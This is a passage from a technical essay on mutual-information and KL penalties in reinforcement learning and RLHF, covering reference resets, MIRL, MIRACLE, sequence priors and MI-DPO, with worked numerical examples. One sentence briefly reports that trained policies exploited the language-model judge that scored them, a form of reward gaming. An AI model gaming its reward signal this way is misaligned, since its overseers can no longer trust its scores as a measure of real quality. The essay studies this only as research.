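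The experiments are good evidence that a restricted prior can speed up learning, but they don't show that mutual information is the reason. Galashov and colleagues also tried the KL divergence in reverse, with the default policy first, and found no significant difference in learning. The reversed penalty is not in general a bound on the mutual information, so the speed-up probably doesn't depend on the penalty being one. The comparison with the baseline may also slightly favour the default policy, because the researchers tuned the baseline for each task, then kept its best settings and tuned the default policy's settings as well.

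### A frozen reference that sees the prompt

In RLHF the prior is a reference policy π_ref(y|x), a language model with fixed weights. Lambert writes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that it is most often the instruction-tuned model. To compute the penalty, a program runs the reference on the same prompt and response as the policy. Some implementations compute the divergence over whole responses and others token by token. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the two are equal in expectation if later tokens count as much as earlier ones. In both versions, the reference sees the whole prompt.

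When the prior sees the whole prompt, the conditional mutual information is zero, so the RLHF penalty consists entirely of the mismatch term between the policy and the reference. This term remains only because the reference is frozen. If the reference were optimised as well, it would match the policy and the penalty would be zero.

We can still compare this penalty with I(X;Y). Multiplying and dividing by m(y) once more gives

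Σₓ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) = I(X;Y) − Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) log [π_ref(y|x)/m(y)].

The subtracted term is large when the reference already links the policy's responses to their prompts. A policy can therefore depend heavily on the prompt without penalty if it does so in the same way as the reference. The subtracted term can also be negative, which makes the RLHF penalty larger than the mutual information.

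Suppose the reference in the capitals example gives the correct answer with probability 0.7, the generic answer with probability 0.2 and each wrong answer with probability 0.05.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL to reference (nats) | Rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference | 0.82 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always correct | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| Random city | 0.33 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Always generic | 0.60 | 1.61 | 0 |

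The two policies that ignore the prompt have the lowest rate and the highest KL divergence. Any policy that ignores the prompt has a KL divergence of at least 0.58 nats from this reference, because the reference answers differently for each country. An information penalty is lower for always giving the generic answer than for copying the reference, whereas the RLHF penalty is lower for copying the reference.

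At β = 2, the best policy under the information penalty gives everyone the generic answer, while the best policy under the RLHF penalty gives the correct answer 87% of the time and the generic one 11% of the time, at a rate of 0.88 nats. As the RLHF penalty gets stronger, the rate approaches the reference policy's 0.51 nats, whereas a strong enough information penalty brings it to zero.

The prompt distribution also plays a different role. The RLHF penalty has no prior that all prompts share, so each prompt is a separate problem, and asking about Kenya more often leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the information penalty, a change in the mix of prompts changes the optimal prior and can change the answer to every prompt. (A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so in practice they influence one another under any penalty.)

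A stronger RLHF penalty can even raise the rate. Suppose a flawed reward model gives the generic answer a reward of 1 and the correct answer only 0.6. At β = 20, the best policy almost always gives the generic answer, so its rate is close to zero. At β = 5, where the penalty is four times as strong, the rate is 0.34 nats. The reward favours the same answer for every prompt, while the penalty preserves some of the reference policy's dependence on the prompt. An information penalty, like the reward, would favour giving every prompt the same answer.

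Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found a similar effect in language models. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, then tested whether the models could still answer from either side when instructed to. After the same number of training steps, models trained with a weaker KL penalty followed these instructions less often. When models failed to follow them on multiple-choice questions, they gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt specified.

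The models' responses had thus come to depend less on part of the prompt, and a stronger penalty slowed this change. But the training signal was deliberately one-sided. If the reward had favoured following the instruction, a weaker penalty might well have made the models more responsive to it.

### Distance from a starting model

The RLHF penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on the training prompts. The scheme for sending a single response through shared randomness lets us interpret this distance in bits. If the receiver already has the prompt and the reference model, KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) is roughly the length of the message needed to produce one of the policy's responses. If the policy copies the reference, no message is needed, however closely the responses fit their prompts.

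Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the same objective as Bayesian inference. The reference policy π_ref gives the prior probability of each response to a prompt, and exp(βr(x,y)) acts as the likelihood. The posterior is the optimal policy given by the exponential solution.

is then the posterior.

Genewein and colleagues used a rejection-sampling scheme to represent search time. In the capitals example, with the original rewards, β = 1 and responses drawn from the reference, the scheme accepts every correct answer, 67% of generic answers and 37% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the accepted responses are 80% correct, 15% generic and 2% for each wrong city. This distribution is exactly the optimal policy for the RLHF penalty.

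With a fixed prior, maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the optimal policy. The optimal policy here is the posterior, so training is variational inference.

On the Bayesian view, the penalty is part of the goal, because pure reward maximisation puts all the probability on the top-scoring responses, even if the reward is accurate and people would prefer a varied set of good answers. Critics reply that people usually want the best answer, and that developers who value variety should include it in the reward. They treat the penalty as a practical way to slow the policy's change and keep its responses in the range where the reward model is still accurate.

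These views have different implications for changing the reference during training. If the penalty is only a practical device, developers can change the reference whenever this helps. On the Bayesian view, however, replacing the prior with the posterior and then applying the same reward again counts the same evidence twice.

### Resetting the reference

Many developers do change the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following in a series of eight or more runs. As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. To fix this, NVIDIA did a "hard reset" when validation scores fell or stopped improving, replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimiser.

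Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, also list DeepSeek's training procedures and the methods behind the Kimi models as examples of resets. They work out what happens if each round of training reaches its exact optimum before the next reset. In the notation used here, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) exp(tβr(x,y)),

where π_base is the original starting model. Every round multiplies in another factor of exp(βr), so t rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at tβ.

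This procedure closely resembles the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, but it updates the prior differently. Blahut-Arimoto averages the policy over prompts, so the prior does not depend on the prompt, while a reference reset copies the policy separately for each prompt. As a result, the penalty converges to zero under reference resets, whereas under Blahut-Arimoto it converges to 1/β times the mutual information.

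Starting from the reference in the capitals example, five rounds at β = 1 bring the correct answer to 96% and the generic answer to 4%. The policy is then 0.24 nats from the original reference, but the KL divergence in the fifth round is only 0.004 nats. The rate has risen from 0.51 to 1.05 nats, and further rounds would take it to 1.10. With resets, β controls how far the policy moves in each round but does not limit how far it eventually goes. There is no fixed trade-off between reward and rate unless training stops after a set number of rounds.

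If training always reached the exact optimum, a developer could get the same result as resets by keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that divides the penalty's weight by i in round i. Each round has the same optimum under both methods if the earlier rounds converged. The schedule did notably better than a constant weight, but not as well as resets. The researchers attribute this gap to the fact that a reset keeps the policy close to the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round, while a weaker penalty on the original reference does not.

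Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on optimisation. They construct a problem with one prompt, where the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training with a fixed reference raises the expected reward steadily, yet the probability of the best response first shrinks to almost nothing. Training then stalls because the policy hardly ever produces the response it needs to learn from. The number of steps required grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept.

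Resets avoid the stall because each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy near the previous round's policy, and the small improvements add up. The guarantees on the total number of training steps cover simplified algorithms that adjust only the weights on a model's fixed features, so they don't extend directly to training a whole network. The benefit of resets is unrelated to the rate, because the example has only one prompt and the mutual information is therefore zero throughout.

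Experiments on full-scale recipes support resets less directly. NVIDIA's second run kept the first run's settings after a hard reset. Validation scores recovered and kept improving, but the reset also restarted the optimiser. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially without resets and the KL penalty, but the experiment removed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

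Galashov and colleagues compared a moving reference with a restricted prior on the quadruped's moving-target task. One agent's prior was an older copy of its own policy, updated every 100 steps, and the other's was the proprioceptive default policy. Both agents beat the baseline, and the restricted prior did better than the older copy. The older copy receives the same information as the current policy, so it doesn't encourage the agent to behave alike in different situations.

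### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers leave out the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, drops it for models that learn to write long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that these models move far from their starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. The system also checks final answers against known solutions, so it has no learned reward model for the model to exploit.

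NVIDIA kept a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001 (nominally a β of 10,000 here). It argued that the reasons for removing the penalty mostly apply to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own starting model could already reason coherently. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that the same coefficient was enough to prevent this, though the researchers think it may be peculiar to their task.

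A KL penalty does not reliably protect against a reward model's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the resulting policies exploited the training judge in similar ways.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) changes the reward instead. The method has no explicit KL penalty and adds a bonus that hedges against errors in the reward model. It uses the KL divergence only to track how far the policy has drifted and to adjust the amount of hedging. The policy's best score from a separate, stronger reward model was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard algorithms.

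Without a penalty, 1/β is zero and the objective is expected reward alone. Rate-distortion theory still gives the lowest rate at which a policy can get the maximum reward, but the objective no longer favours a policy with that rate. Suppose two wordings of a generic answer both get the top reward for France, Japan and Kenya. A policy that always uses the same wording has a rate of zero. One that uses the second wording only for Kenya has a rate of 0.64 nats and the same reward. Even a tiny information penalty would favour the first policy, while a tiny RLHF penalty would favour the reference policy's mix of wordings. With neither penalty, the result depends on the starting point and the details of training.

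Leaving out the KL term doesn't always remove the pull towards an earlier policy. The Kimi methods have no separate KL term, but they fit the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) to the rewards, where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. Huang and colleagues show that this implicitly penalises movement away from π_t. In effect, the reference resets every round, so the pull restrains each update without limiting the rate of the final policy.

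## Applying the penalty to sequences of actions or tokens

In a sequential task, each action affects the states that come up later. A robot that turns left faces different surroundings from one that turns right, and a language model's first word becomes part of the input for its second. Reinforcement learning describes such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An agent in state s takes action a, receives reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The penalised objective is now a sum over time steps t:

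E Σ_t γ^t { r(s_t,a_t) − (1/β) log [π(a_t|s_t)/q(a_t)] }.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

The one-step identity still applies to any given policy. The best prior q(a) is the policy's average action distribution over the states it visits, weighted by the same discounts, and with this prior the penalty reduces to a mutual information between state and action. The discounts add up to 1/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 a policy with a rate of 0.1 nats has a total penalty of 10 nats before multiplying by 1/β. Grau-Moya and colleagues show that as γ approaches 1, the problem becomes maximising the average reward per step under a limit on the long-run mutual information.

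But a local optimum need no longer be global, because the policy now affects how often each state occurs.

### A problem with two local optima

Suppose an agent makes two moves, each left or right, and rewards are not discounted. Moving left twice gives a total reward of 1, moving right twice gives 1.1, and any other path gives 0. The state records the first move, and both moves share one prior.

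A policy that always moves left scores 1, and one that always moves right scores 1.1. Neither has a penalty, because its action never varies. If a fair coin decides the first move and the agent then repeats it, the average reward is 1.05. The prior is now half left and half right, but the state determines the second move, so the penalty is ln 2. At β = 2 the score is 0.70, well below the score of either policy alone. In the one-step problem, by contrast, a mixture of two policies always scored at least the average of their scores.

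Always moving left is therefore a local optimum. An algorithm that alternates between finding the best policy for the current prior and the best prior for the current policy can get stuck there. At β = 2, it gets stuck whenever the starting prior gives moving right a probability below about 44%. Using a separate prior for each of the two moves doesn't prevent this.

### Bellman equations with a fixed prior

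If the prior is fixed, the sequential problem is no harder than usual. Let V(s) be the best score attainable from state s onwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a q(a) exp(β [r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]).

This is the one-step value, (1/β) log Z(x), with future value added to the reward. Value iteration solves it by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If the guess is off by at most δ in every state, the result after one pass is off by at most γδ, so the error shrinks with every pass and there is only one solution. For the corresponding policy, Grau-Moya and colleagues cite Rubin, Shamir and Tishby (2012), *Trading Value and Information in MDPs*, and the 2015 paper by Genewein and colleagues.

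Tishby and Polani (2011) had already put information into the Bellman equation in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*. They objected that the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP ignores the processing needed to carry it out, which may be more than a simple organism or a minimal robot can do. Alongside "value-to-go", the expected future reward, they defined "information-to-go", the information processing needed to specify the future sequence of decisions and actions. They derived a Bellman equation for this quantity and an algorithm that combines Bellman and Blahut-Arimoto iterations, which they demonstrated on grid worlds. Information-to-go also covers processing by the environment, so it is broader than the mutual information between states and actions.

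Tishby and Polani wanted a general framework and did not try to compete with the best learning algorithms of the time.

### Optimising the prior inside the Bellman equation

Once the prior is optimised too, the problem can no longer be solved one state at a time. The prior is the policy averaged over all states, so the value of each state depends on what the policy does in every other state.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya follow Tishby and Polani in computing the prior from a state distribution p(s) that does not depend on the policy. For a given value function V, this leaves exactly the one-step problem, with r(s,a) plus discounted future value as the reward. Their O(1/M) guarantee for Blahut-Arimoto updates applies to this problem.

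The theorem covers a single application of the Bellman equation to a given V. Value iteration applies the equation repeatedly, with a full run of Blahut-Arimoto in each pass, and Leibfried and Grau-Moya do not prove that this outer loop converges or that it has only one possible endpoint. The usual proof assumes that raising future values never lowers the value of any state. This assumption can fail with a shared prior, because a better prospect in one state may shift the prior towards an action that suits that state and away from an action that suits another.

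Their evidence for convergence is that value iteration converged on a 16-by-16 grid where the agent gains 9 for reaching a corner and loses 1 per step. At small β, a uniform prior gave the values of an agent moving at random, while an optimised prior gave the values of the best policy that ignores the agent's position, which can at least favour the two directions that lead to the goal.

A fixed state distribution can penalise an agent for what it would do in states it never reaches. In the left-right example, suppose p(s) gives probability 1/3 to each of the three states: the start, after a left move and after a right move. A policy that moves right at the start and then repeats its first move only ever moves right. But the left move it would make in the unvisited state counts towards the prior, which gives right a probability of only 2/3. Each actual move then has a penalty of ln 1.5, or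 0.41 nats, even though the mutual information over the states the policy visits is zero.

### MIRL: learning the prior from experience

Grau-Moya and colleagues' algorithm, MIRL, estimates the prior from the states the agent actually visits. After each step it updates a running average:

q_new(a) = (1 − α) q_old(a) + α π(a|s),

where s is the current state and α is a small learning rate. If the policy stayed the same, this average would approach the policy's long-run action distribution. (Strictly, the discounted objective calls for discounted state frequencies. Grau-Moya and colleagues accept the resulting bias, which is common in this kind of algorithm.)

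The rest of MIRL is a version of Q-learning, which estimates Q(s,a), the total future score after taking action a in state s. The prior enters in three places:

- The future value in the Q-learning target is the logarithmic formula above, with the learned prior as q.
- When the agent exploits what it has learned, it takes the action with the largest q(a) exp(βQ(s,a)), which need not be the action with the largest Q.
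- When it explores, it draws a random action from the prior. Standard Q-learning explores by drawing all actions equally often.

They first tested MIRL against ordinary Q-learning and soft Q-learning on two grid worlds, with ten random seeds each. Soft Q-learning uses a uniform prior, so it amounts to entropy regularisation. In a corridor of 3 by 20 cells with the goal at the right-hand end, MIRL clearly did better than both and found the correct action sooner. This is the most favourable case for a learned prior, since moving right is useful nearly everywhere. The other world, 8 by 8 cells, required one particular action exactly once on the way to the goal. MIRL did about as well as the others there, although a prior based on frequency might be expected to suppress that action.

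Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail in a harsher task. If an action is essential once but heavily penalised everywhere else, its prior probability may become so small that the agent never tries it. They suggest exploring with a mixture of the prior and a uniform distribution.

The larger test used 19 Atari games, with 50 million steps of play in each. DQN, the standard deep Q-network, was the unregularised baseline. Scores are percentages, where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. The figures below summarise each algorithm's best snapshot in each game.

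| Algorithm | Mean score | Median score | Games in which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 167 | 3 |
| Soft Q-learning | 389 | 231 | 5 |
| MIRL | 413 | 330 | 11 |

The game Boxing, where all three algorithms scored above 2,000%, dominates the means. Grau-Moya and colleagues say the best-snapshot measure is not very robust. Their learning curves are better evidence. By the end of training, MIRL's median score was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than DQN's. MIRL reached soft Q-learning's final score in about half the steps and DQN's in about a fifth.

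Exploration explains only a little of this gain. When soft Q-learning also drew its exploratory actions from the action average, on eight of the games, it improved slightly but remained well short of MIRL. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the learned prior in the values.

### How strongly MIRL's penalty binds

The penalty in MIRL mainly aids learning. In the grid worlds, β grows in proportion to the number of updates, so the penalty is strong while the Q-values are unreliable and fades as they improve. With the constant Grau-Moya and colleagues chose, β would reach about 250 by the end of training. At that value, a difference of 0.02 between two Q-values multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-valued action over the other by about 150. They say that MIRL ends up as ordinary unconstrained Q-learning, which they intended because a lasting penalty would limit its final performance.

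The Atari agents use a different schedule, which sets β from the inverse of the recent error in the Q-values. β usually falls and then settles. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that this fall alone doesn't show that the penalty is getting stronger, because β means little without the scale of the rewards. They therefore plot β times the largest Q-value, which rises or stays high in most games.

That product is a poor guide because the policy depends only on differences between Q-values. Adding 100 to every action's value would greatly increase the product without changing the policy. It is therefore unclear how far the penalty constrained the final Atari policies. The scores are good evidence that a learned prior speeds up learning, but they provide little evidence about how much reward an agent can get at a limited rate.

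### MIRACLE: continuous actions

A running average over a short list of actions does not work when a robot's joint torques are continuous. For these tasks, Leibfried and Grau-Moya built MIRACLE on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy network with an entropy bonus. MIRACLE adds another network to represent the prior and fits it by maximum likelihood to the agent's recent actions.

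Here they dropped the fixed state distribution used in their theorem, because many combinations of joint positions and speeds are impossible in a physics simulator, and there is no sensible distribution to fix in advance. Instead, the prior averages over states in the agent's memory of past experience. The actions stored there come from slightly older policies, so the learned prior differs somewhat from the current marginal, which makes the penalty somewhat larger than the mutual information.

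They compared the algorithms on eight tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, from balancing a pendulum to controlling a humanoid, with ten seeds per task. Their implementations of MIRACLE and SAC differed only in the prior, and both kept β at 10 throughout.

MIRACLE consistently beat SAC on the simpler bodies. Results on the more complex ones were mixed, with the largest gain in Ant, a four-legged walker. MIRACLE was clearly ahead in five of the eight tasks when measured by the best average reward reached so far in training. This measure favours unstable algorithms because it can never fall. In one of the ten Ant runs, MIRACLE's reward began to drop sharply after 800,000 to 900,000 steps, which a best-so-far curve does not show.

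Leibfried and Grau-Moya attribute the weaker results to the penalty keeping the policy close to its past actions, which may not be the actions needed for further improvement. They also tried a more elaborate model of the prior, a variational autoencoder, but it did worse.

### Priors that see earlier actions

Walking is repetitive, but a prior over single actions cannot capture the repetition. If a robot alternates between its left and right legs, the best such prior gives each leg probability 1/2, and every step has a penalty of ln 2. A prior conditioned on the previous action could predict the next one almost perfectly.

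*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) introduces two agents based on this idea. SPAC's prior is a transformer that learns to predict the next action from recent ones without seeing the state. LZ-SAC replaces the learned prior with LZ4, a general-purpose compression program, and penalises each action by the extra length it adds to the compressed record of recent actions.

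The experiments compared LZ-SAC and SPAC with SAC and MIRACLE on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five seeds each. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and MIRACLE in most tasks and at worst matched SAC. SPAC performed best on two tasks, a swinging acrobot and a swimming fish, but reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the hopper, cheetah and walker bodies. SPAC tended to hold some joints still and switch others between two extremes, which made its actions easy to predict.

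These experiments also provide an independent test of MIRACLE, with less favourable results than Leibfried and Grau-Moya reported. Without noise, SAC generally did better than MIRACLE. This suggests that the advantage of an optimised single-action prior depends on the setting, but it does not refute their results, because the tasks and the implementation were both different.

Saanum and colleagues also added noise to the agents' observations. LZ-SAC had the highest return at every noise level, which they attribute partly to robustness. But its return fell to 28% of its noise-free level, while SAC's fell to 30%, so LZ-SAC's lead comes more from better performance in general than from losing a smaller share of its return to noise.

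They describe the penalty as an upper bound on the mutual information between states and actions. That is true for a prior that sees nothing, but not for a prior that sees earlier actions. If the policy depends only on the current state and the prior sees all earlier actions, the smallest possible penalty at step t is

I(S_t;A_t) − I(A_t;A_<t),

where A_<t stands for the earlier actions. The subtracted term is what those actions already reveal about the next one. For the robot that alternates its legs, the mutual information between state and action is 0.69 nats at every step, but once it has started walking, the penalty is zero. The quantity that the penalty does bound is the conditional mutual information given the earlier actions, as with any prior that has partial access to the input.

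### When the best controller ignores the state

In later theoretical work, *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) studies the optimal policy when actions do affect the states. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, the cost is quadratic, and each time step has its own Gaussian prior. In control engineering, this is the standard case that people can solve by hand.

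The single-step version of their problem shows the main effect. Suppose the state x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, the next state is x + u plus noise, and the cost is half the square of the action u plus half the square of the next state. Without a penalty, the best action is −0.5x. Solving the penalised problem gives the following.

| β | Average action | Variance of the action given x | Rate (nats) | Variance with an entropy bonus instead |
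|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.08x | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1 | −0.25x | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.38x | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −0.48x | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.05 |

A larger entropy bonus always makes the action more random and leaves the average action at −0.5x. With an information penalty, the action becomes more random at first as β falls and the penalty strengthens, then less random. When β is 0.5 or below, the action is always zero, because a random action that ignores the state would raise the cost without saving any information.

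Enami and Kashima prove that this pattern holds at both extremes for any number of steps. If the penalty is strong enough, the unique optimal policy is deterministic and ignores the state, even when the system is unstable and the state would grow without control. If the penalty is weak enough, and the system meets some technical conditions, every optimal policy is random and responds to the state. In between, a controller with several inputs may vary some combinations of them and hold others constant, which is the same threshold effect as in the one-step Gaussian problem. As the penalty gets stronger, the total mutual information never rises, but the policy's randomness can increase or decrease.

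In these algorithms, raising 1/β to get more exploration, as one might with SAC, can eventually remove exploration altogether. Enami and Kashima also mention a use in privacy. If an eavesdropper sees the control input but not the state, the mutual information measures how much the input reveals about the state.

They call it restrictive to assume that the policy doesn't affect the state distribution, and they do without that assumption, but their guarantee for the alternating algorithm is weaker as a result. The algorithm approaches the set of points where neither update changes anything, and such a point need not be optimal, as the example of always moving left shows. Their result that the algorithm reaches the optimum requires the strong-penalty condition. In a numerical example with five time steps and two inputs, the algorithm behaved as predicted at both extremes of the penalty. With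 intermediate penalties, it kept randomness in some directions and lost it in others.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) applies rate-distortion theory to the description of the task, merging state-action pairs that have similar consequences so that the agent can plan in a smaller problem. Distortion measures how much two pairs differ in reward and in what follows. The agent starts with a coarse description and moves to a finer one once its planning error is no larger than the error from merging. In three small benchmarks, agents reached optimal performance with an effective number of pairs that was 13% to 32% of the original number. As in MIRL's grid worlds, β rises during learning, but the purpose is to simplify planning, and the method does not penalise the dependence of the final policy's actions on the state.

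### From responses to tokens

A language model generates its response one token at a time. The state is the prompt x together with the tokens so far, y_<t, and the action is the next token, y_t. This reduces to the one-step problem as long as the prior is conditioned on the earlier tokens, even though the state depends on the model's earlier choices, as it does in the difficult sequential case.

Both the policy and such a prior give a whole response the product of its token probabilities:

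π(y|x) = Π_t π(y_t|x,y_<t) and q(y) = Π_t q(y_t|y_<t).

As with the RLHF penalty, the expected per-token KL divergences therefore add up, without discounting, to the penalty on whole responses:

E Σ_t KL(π(·|x,y_<t)‖q(·|y_<t)) = Σₓ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖q).

The best prior is again the marginal m(y), now broken into next-token predictions:

m(y_t|y_<t) = Σₓ p(x|y_<t) π(y_t|x,y_<t).

Here p(x|y_<t) is the probability that the prompt was x given the tokens so far, and the prior averages the policy's predictions over prompts, weighted by this probability. With this prior, the expected penalty on token t is I(X;Y_t|Y_<t), the new information that the token carries about the prompt. By the chain rule, these terms add up to I(X;Y).

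The optimal policies agree too. For a fixed prior, let V(x,y_≤t) be the best future score after the first t tokens, with the reward arriving at the end. The Bellman equation gives

π(y_t|x,y_<t) = q(y_t|y_<t) exp(β [V(x,y_≤t) − V(x,y_<t)]).

When we multiply the token probabilities together, every intermediate value cancels. The starting value is (1/β) log Z(x) and the final value is r(x,y), so the product is q(y) exp(βr(x,y))/Z(x), which is the one-step solution.

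### What happens if the prior cannot see earlier tokens

The priors in MIRL and MIRACLE see neither the state nor earlier actions. Copied directly to language models, that design would give one distribution over tokens, u(y_t), for every position in every response. The total penalty would then be

I(X;Y) + KL(m‖q) with q(y) = Π_t u(y_t).

The second term is large whenever earlier tokens help to predict later ones, which is true of all fluent text.

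Suppose a policy answers the capitals questions in full sentences, such as "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi", and each word is one token. The table gives the expected penalty in nats for each word of that sentence under the best prior of each kind.

| Word | Prior sees earlier words | Prior sees only the position | Prior sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.79 |
| capital | 0 | 0 | 1.79 |
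| of | 0 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Kenya | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.89 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Nairobi | 0 | 1.10 | 2.89 |
| Total | 1.10 | 2.20 | 12.95 |

Only the first total equals the mutual information, ln 3. "Kenya" already identifies the prompt, so "Nairobi" adds no information about it. A prior conditioned only on position therefore penalises the same information twice, and one that is the same at every position also penalises the response for following the grammar.

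A policy that answers every prompt with "You can find that in an atlas" has zero mutual information between prompts and responses. But under the best prior that conditions on nothing, each of the sentence's seven different words adds ln 7 to the penalty. The total is 7 ln 7, or 13.6 nats, which is more than the penalty for answering correctly. A policy could avoid the penalty only by repeating a single word.

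The problem gets worse as responses get longer. With 50,000 prompts, the mutual information is at most 10.8 nats, while the extra term grows with each token. If context makes each token 3 nats more predictable on average, a 500-token response has an extra penalty of 1,500 nats, and the mutual information is negligible by comparison. A prior that conditions on only the last few tokens avoids penalising local grammar but still penalises consistency over longer stretches, such as using the same name throughout.

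### Why memory in the prior restores a single optimum

Conditioning the prior on earlier actions also removes the trap in the left-right example. If a policy moves left twice or right twice with equal probability, this prior gives each first move probability 1/2 and the matching second move probability 1. The mixture has no penalty and scores 1.05, the average of the two policies' scores. Starting from always left, any shift of probability towards always right now raises the score.

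For a single response to a prompt, the objective is concave by the one-step proof, because the whole response counts as one action and the prompt distribution is fixed. The same reasoning extends to conversations, where the user's next message depends on what the model wrote. Here the policy conditions on the whole conversation so far, and the prior conditions only on the model's own earlier tokens. Tossing a coin before the conversation to choose between two policies gives a mixture whose expected reward is the average of theirs. With the best prior, the penalty is the KL divergence between the actual distribution over whole conversations and the one that would result if the user reacted in the same way but the model wrote without access to the user's messages. Since KL divergence is convex, the mixture's penalty is at most the average of the two policies' penalties. The objective is therefore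 concave in the policy's probabilities for whole sequences of responses, although not in its separate next-token probabilities.

In a conversation, the penalty becomes the directed information, which counts only the influence of the user's messages on the model's later tokens. The ordinary mutual information between the user's messages and the model's would also count the effect of the model's responses on what the user writes next.

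## Using the idea to train language models

In January 2025, Tutunov and colleagues applied the mutual-information penalty to preference training for language models. Their method, MI-DPO, generalises direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF.

DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which a person preferred one (the winner, y_w) to the other (the loser, y_l). It assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability of preferring y_w is σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). DPO skips the separate reward model of RLHF by solving the exponential formula for the reward:

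r(x,y) = (1/β) log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + (1/β) log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Only the policy and the reference remain, and training can adjust the policy directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

MI-DPO follows the same steps with a general prior q(y) in place of the reference policy. Its loss, averaged over pairs, is

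−log σ( (1/β) log [π(y_w|x)/q(y_w)] − (1/β) log [π(y_l|x)/q(y_l)] ).

Tutunov and colleagues' formula for a fixed reference policy has β in the wrong place, so anyone who follows it gets a coefficient of β in front of the log-ratios instead of 1/β. Dierking and colleagues define the penalty the same way and have the correct exponent, βr.

### Eight methods as special cases

DPO has many variants. Tutunov and colleagues take the loss of an existing variant and work out which prior would make the MI-DPO loss equal to it. In the table, n is the length of the response in tokens, and c and η are constants.

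| Method | Prior that recovers it | Contains the policy being trained? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | π_ref(y\|x) | No |
| DICE | The policy from the previous round | No |
| R-DPO | π_ref(y\|x) exp(−cn) | No |
| Entropy-controllable DPO | π_ref(y\|x) π(y\|x)^(1−η) | Yes |
| SimPO | π(y\|x)^(1−1/n), times a factor that is larger for the winner | Yes |
| TDPO | π_ref(y\|x), times a factor that falls with the per-token KL from reference to policy | Yes |
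| TIS-DPO | A token-weighted mixture of reference and policy, times a KL factor | Yes |
| SparsePO | As TIS-DPO, with learned masks as the weights | Yes |

R-DPO, which discourages needlessly long responses, is the easiest to work through. Its prior multiplies the reference probability by exp(−cn), so each extra token makes a response less likely under the prior. Putting this into the log-ratio gives

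(1/β) log [π(y|x)/q(y)] = (1/β) log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + (c/β) n + a constant.

The constant comes from normalising the prior. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Subtracting the loser's expression from the winner's leaves the DPO difference plus (c/β)(n_w − n_l), which is the R-DPO loss. When the winner is the longer response, this extra term is positive and already accounts for part of the preference, so training raises the winner's probability less. (Tutunov and colleagues also call the constant c "β". It has to be a separate number, because otherwise the length coefficient c/β would always be 1.)

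SimPO has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and uses a target margin between them. To reproduce the margin, the prior must give the winning response a bonus, so it has to depend on which response won. Tutunov and colleagues therefore assume that no response both wins and loses for the same prompt.

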